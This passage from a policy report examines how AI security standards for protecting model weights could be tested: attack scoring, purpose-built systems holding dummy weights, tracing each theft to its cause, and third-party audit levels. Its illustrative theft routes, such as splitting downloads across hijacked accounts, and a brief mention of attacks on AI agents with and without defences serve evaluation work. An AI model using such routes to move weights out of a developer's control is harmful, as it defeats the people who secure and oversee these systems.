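A successful attack does not automatically fail the product. The evaluator scores the attack's difficulty on five factors and adds the scores. In IPA's example, an expert succeeds within two weeks by modifying a tool from the internet.

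| Factor | Lowest score | Example of a higher score | Score in IPA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a day: 0 | Two weeks to a month: 4 | 2 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Sensitive information: 7 | 0 |
| Opportunity for access | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Custom-built: 7 | 4 |
| Total | | | 12 |

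At the three lowest of the seven assurance levels, a product must resist attacks that score up to 9. At the fourth, it must resist attacks that score up to 13. The product in the example would therefore pass at the third level and fail at the fourth. By the same reasoning, a theft by an OC5 team does not show that SL3 has failed.

Evaluators can still learn from attacks just above the required level. In its guidance, the Swedish agency FMV tells evaluators to report weaknesses that an attacker one category stronger could exploit. Testers of an OC3 claim could likewise report what an OC4 attacker might have done.

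Common Criteria is less suited to finding omissions. The developer writes the document that lists the product's security functions and operating assumptions, and a flaw that affects none of those functions does not count as a vulnerability. If an AI developer's document assumed that all employees were trustworthy, theft by an employee would not count against the product. A test of a standard therefore needs a threat model that the tested party did not write.

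The 2022 edition of Common Criteria describes two main approaches to evaluation, attack-based and specification-based (ISO/IEC, 2022). A test of a standard needs elements of both, because evaluators must check the system against the standard's text before they attack it.

### Turning a requirement into a claim

A claim is a prediction of what should happen if developers follow a requirement, for example that a criminal group with one researcher's login will fail to copy the weights within eight weeks. Attackers can prove such a prediction wrong.

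The standard needs to specify both the thefts developers must prevent and the measures they must use. If it required only that developers stop criminal groups from stealing weights, every theft by such a group would count as a failure to conform, never as a flaw in the standard. Nobody could tell which thefts restricted software should prevent if the standard required only that developers use it.

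Some existing schemes already specify tests alongside requirements. For network devices such as routers, ND iTC publishes a mandatory document for developers, evaluators and users that specifies which aspects of a product are tested, and how deeply. ETSI's *Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025) applies the Common Criteria vulnerability assessment alongside ETSI's method of threat analysis. It also includes a clause on addressing evaluation while a standard is in development, when untestable requirements are easiest to fix.

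### Building a minimally conforming system

The closest precedent for this step is a study of Cyber Essentials, a UK certification scheme with five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and software updates. The NCSC says its forerunner, CESG, investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of these controls would have stopped them.

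Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015) assessed the scheme on paper in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*. They chose 200 known software and hardware vulnerabilities at random and modelled the networks of four small firms, with and without the controls. They assumed a remote attacker with openly available tools and no extensive specialist knowledge.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later account by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports that 137 of the vulnerabilities applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 95 of them (69%), partly mitigated 40 and did not mitigate 2. A UK government evaluation cites the study as showing that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities, but that figure includes the partly mitigated ones. Attackers could exploit 38 of those 40 until a supplier released a patch.

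The comparison probably exaggerates the scheme's benefit as well. The researchers counted none of the vulnerabilities as mitigated when the controls were absent. A real firm without a certificate would probably install some updates and have some kind of firewall, so certification would make less difference.

Such and colleagues avoided penetration tests because small firms often cannot separate test systems from live ones. They relied instead on two researchers' independent judgements about whether each control would work. They also assumed almost perfect adherence to the scheme, which is right for judging the scheme's text but makes the figures too optimistic for ordinary firms.

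Evaluators of an AI security standard could build a working system instead of a paper model. The system would hold dummy weights, a file of random numbers as large as a real model, which testers could steal without causing harm. Before the attacks began, an assessor would confirm that the system met every requirement.

Several teams should build the system separately, each using the cheapest design that the assessor would accept. If ETSI's term "proportionate protections" led them to very different designs, the term's vagueness would be clear before anyone attacked the systems. The builders would also discover which rules are impractical.

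A purpose-built system lacks the forgotten accounts and temporary fixes of a real company. It also has no real employees, so it cannot show whether staff vetting or training works. Evaluators would have to test those controls at companies that volunteered, after checking that the companies conformed to the standard.

### Attacking with and without the control

The testers should have the same resources as the attacker described in the claim. Evaluators can estimate the testers' detection rate by planting known flaws in a separate system. No commercial team can fully imitate an OC5 attacker, so for claims about OC5, evaluators could give the testers a head start or state that the claim remains untested.

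Suppose the standard requires staff to use the weights only through restricted software. The comparison system would be identical except that staff could open the weight files directly. Evaluators would assign teams to the two systems at random, so that the best testers did not all attack the same one.

| Thefts with the control | Thefts without it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | The control helps |
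| Many | Many | The control does not stop this attacker |
| Few | Few | Other controls stop the attacker, or the testers are too weak |
| Many | Few | The control adds a weakness, or the difference is due to chance |

Nasr and colleagues made a similar comparison in their attacks on AI agents, with and without each defence. They could test dozens of scenarios with little effort, but an attack on a whole network may take weeks, so a test may include only a few. With so few campaigns, chance alone can produce a large gap. For example, teams might succeed in one of five campaigns with the control and four of five without it. If the control made no difference and five of the ten campaigns succeeded, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about one time in ten.

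Recording how long each theft took and how far each failed attack got would provide more information than counting thefts. AI agents could make extra campaigns affordable, and their mistakes would do little damage on a test system. However, repeated runs of the same agent would not be independent tests.

### Tracing each success to its cause

Once an attack has succeeded, evaluators can identify the cause by asking four questions in order:

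1. Was the attacker within the claim? If not, the result does not count against it.
2. Did the standard cover the route and the asset? If not, the cause is omission.
3. Could assessors agree on what the text required? If not, the cause is vagueness.
4. Did the system do what the text required? If not, the cause is non-conformity.

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the cause is insufficiency.

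Most attacks have several stages, and each stage may have a different cause. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) separates these causes by using reports of 45 real breaches to draw each breach as a fault tree, a diagram of the events that combined to cause it. The paper then marks the points where a control could have interrupted the attack.

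The 45 diagrams contained 209 such points. The researchers judged that Cyber Essentials controls alone could have blocked the attack at 108, other controls alone at 46, and a combination at 55. The most common additional control was logging and monitoring, which could have helped in 26 of the breaches. This is evidence of an omission, at least if the scheme is meant to stop attackers who have already got in. Its designers may have left monitoring out to keep the scheme simple and cheap.

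The choice of attacks can affect which controls look valuable. Software updates contributed most in the study by Such and colleagues, who started with a list of software and hardware flaws. In the breaches that Badva and colleagues examined, updates were relevant to only 19 cases, while firewalls and secure configuration were each relevant to 39. Testers of a standard should therefore be free to choose their own attack routes instead of working through a list.

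Fault trees rely on hindsight, because nobody can rerun a real breach with the missing control in place. With a test system, however, evaluators can revise the standard's text, builders can change the system to match, and the testers can repeat the original attack. A new team should also look for other ways in, since the revision may close only one route.

Common Criteria has a procedure for correcting its text. CCMB (2025) collects errors, inconsistencies and problems that arise in applying the standard, and proposes a correction or interpretation for each. An AI security standard would need a similar channel, which Stevens and colleagues could not find for the compliance standards they audited. Revisions should also be able to remove controls. If repeated tests show no difference with and without a control, and it is not a backup, dropping it would help prevent the build-up of useless rules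 that Herley describes.

### A vague requirement rewritten

ETSI's provision that developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" for confidential weights could become testable if it specified the details below. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Rewritten text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Developers shall store a finished model's weights only on listed servers, let staff use them only through software that cannot copy files, and limit each account to 1 gigabyte of data a day from those servers |
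| Attacker | An OC3 criminal group of ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million |
| Starting access | One researcher's login and a plan of the network |
| Duration | Eight weeks |
| Pass rule | In five campaigns by separate teams against a minimally conforming system, no team obtains more than 10% of the weights |
| Retest date | After 12 months, or earlier if the restricted software, the storage network or the available attack tools change substantially |

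An assessor can now check whether a developer followed the rule, and a tester can check whether the rule works. The text is also more rigid, but the standard could reduce that drawback by accepting a different set of controls that passed the same test.

The pass rule would provide only modest assurance. If all five campaigns failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns would still be 45%. That figure should appear with the result.

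Suppose the dummy weight file is 1,000 gigabytes and evaluators record these five findings:

| Finding | Cause | Does it count against the standard? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find the whole file in a backup on an unlisted server | Non-conformity | No | Remove the backup and repeat the campaign |
| Testers take over two more accounts and download 1 gigabyte a day through each of the three for five weeks, 105 gigabytes in total | Insufficiency | Yes | Limit the total for all accounts |
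| Testers copy a nearly finished version of the model from the training cluster | Omission | Yes | Extend the rule to intermediate copies |
| Testers record weights that the software displays on screen, and assessors disagree about whether displayed data counts towards the limit | Vagueness | Yes | Define what counts |
| A government team gets in through a secret flaw in the processors | Attacker outside the claim | No | Record the result for levels meant to stop OC5 |

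A report would make the standard look worse than it is if it only counted five successful thefts, and better than it is if it dismissed the backup and the government team but overlooked the training cluster. Evaluators could also have found the problem with multiple accounts by simple arithmetic, so they should check the numbers in a requirement before paying for an attack.

### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposals

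Someone would still have to check individual companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, because testing only its best-known product can miss a weaker system elsewhere. For example, a developer might protect its public interface well but leave its stored model weights exposed.

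The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | The model's interface, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Several systems in more depth, incident records, and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample | $1 million or more |
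| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

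An AAL measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whereas RAND's security levels concern resistance to attack. An auditor at AAL-3 could be very confident that a company's weights are easy to steal. An AAL-1 audit would give little evidence about whether they could be stolen, because it mainly tests a model through its interface. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the results of any penetration test, even if the company hired the testers separately.

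To protect company secrets, auditors could examine sensitive material on the developer's premises or in a secure test environment. The developer should not be able to observe or influence the tests. If it refuses access without good reason, the auditors should draw an adverse conclusion.

These audits would mostly show whether companies keep their promises and follow existing standards. They could also help judge the standards if auditors recorded which requirement applied to each weakness and whether the company had met it. Similar failures at several companies that met the requirements would suggest a fault in the standard.

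### Continuous tests, joint exercises and validity research

*AI Security Priorities* also says that companies and regulators lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards. The audit protocols it proposes would specify which documents to examine, which technical tests to run, whom to interview and how to choose samples. Auditors would use them to check what a company has implemented as well as what it has written down.

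*AI Security Priorities* recommends continuous checks between periodic audits. One model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at each operating reactor site. At an AI company, automated tools could check daily whether access limits on model weights still work. These tools are suited to finding known faults, such as an account that should have lost its access, but a skilled team would still have to look for unexpected routes to the weights.

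The paper also recommends joint exercises in which attackers and defenders share what they see as an attack unfolds, like the purple teaming at the end of a DORA test. Defenders can improve their detection rules immediately, but a joint exercise cannot show whether they would have noticed the attack without help. Evaluators of a standard should therefore run the attack in secret first, then use the joint exercise to trace its causes and try out repairs.

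Researchers would then need to test the protocols themselves. *AI Security Priorities* lists three questions: whether the protocols find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach consistent results, and whether organisations that score well suffer fewer incidents. Planting flaws in a system can help answer the first question, and having two teams assess the same system can help answer the second. The third will take much longer to answer because known thefts of frontier models are rare. The paper also suggests examining whether poor assessments create a false sense of security.

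### Objections and safeguards

Companies may prepare only for the tests they expect. A company that knows testers will look for copies in backups may tidy the backups and neglect the training cluster. Eurosmart (2019), an industry association, adds that attackers can also learn from a known set of tests which parts of a product nobody examined. A standard can reduce this problem by publishing the type of attacker, starting access, test duration and pass rule while leaving the methods to the testers. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and to register their questions and success criteria before seeing any results.

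No company owns the minimally conforming system, so none can prepare it for the test. But the body that wrote the standard would want the system to pass, so that body should not choose the testers or decide which findings count.

Who pays the testers is just as important, because they may hope for repeat business. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They note that auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. A similar limit could be hard to meet in AI because the field has so few frontier developers.

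At AAL-3, the money for an audit would have to come from a source other than the company under audit. For a test of a standard, every company that wants to claim conformity could contribute to a common fund that pays the testers. Each company would then have less influence over the testers, though the industry as a whole could still press for an easy test. Government funding or outside board members could limit that pressure. The people who propose more auditing also have interests. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include employees of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which carry out assessments and could gain work from its recommendations.

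Publishing the findings could help thieves, but keeping all of them secret would prevent outsiders from judging the test. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would receive a summary after the auditor had confirmed that it was fair. Feffer and colleagues ask organisers to justify withholding or delaying any details.

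A purpose-built test system makes it easier to limit what is kept secret, because it contains no company's real weights or network plans. The revised standard could still reveal a weakness. If a new edition capped the total data that all accounts together could download, attackers would know to try several accounts against companies that still followed the old edition. The standards body should warn those companies privately and give them a short deadline to fix the weakness before it publishes the new edition.

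Legal risk can also discourage good testers. A developer might suspend a researcher's account or threaten to sue, and an auditor might fear a lawsuit if a critical report lowered a company's share price. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting good-faith testing from lawsuits and account suspensions under published rules, but only if testers disclose flaws responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. They oppose blanket immunity because it could leave nobody liable for harm that an audit should have prevented.

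Developers can offer much of this protection without legislation by publishing clear permission to test and promising not to retaliate. Testing a purpose-built system reduces the risk further, because its owner can authorise the attack. The owner would still need permission from any cloud provider whose machines it rented.

Cost is a serious objection for small firms, because an AAL-1 audit could cost more than a small developer earns in a year. But the standard needs testing only once per edition or retest, not once per company. In the rewritten example, five campaigns by ten people for eight weeks would take 16,000 hours. At $60 an hour, the rate in the study by Lin and colleagues, the labour would cost $960,000, or about $1.9 million with five more campaigns against the comparison system. Experienced red teams would charge more. If 100 companies shared the $1.9 million cost at the $60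 rate, each would pay about $19,000.

A small firm could then rely mainly on a cheap check that it conforms to the tested standard. That check would mean more than it does today, because evaluators would have evidence that the controls work when a company implements them properly. Firms that need their own technical test could have one done on a fixed budget. iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard, EN 17640, that defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task so that evaluators can plan within a set time. Such a test costs less but leaves less time to search for flaws, so the report of a pass should state how long the evaluators spent.

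Results can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions its conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If an important condition changes, the certificate should lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviews it. They suggest checking slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically. They acknowledge that experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

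A standard can become outdated even if the systems it protects don't change, because attackers improve. In IPA's example, the attack scored 12 partly because it needed an expert. If an AI agent let a layman carry out the same attack in the same time, the score would fall to 6, and a product that had passed at the lowest assurance levels would now fail. Retest rules should therefore cover new attack tools as well as new models. The standards body could rerun its most difficult past attacks whenever a much more capable hacking model appeared, and suspend any claim that no longer held.
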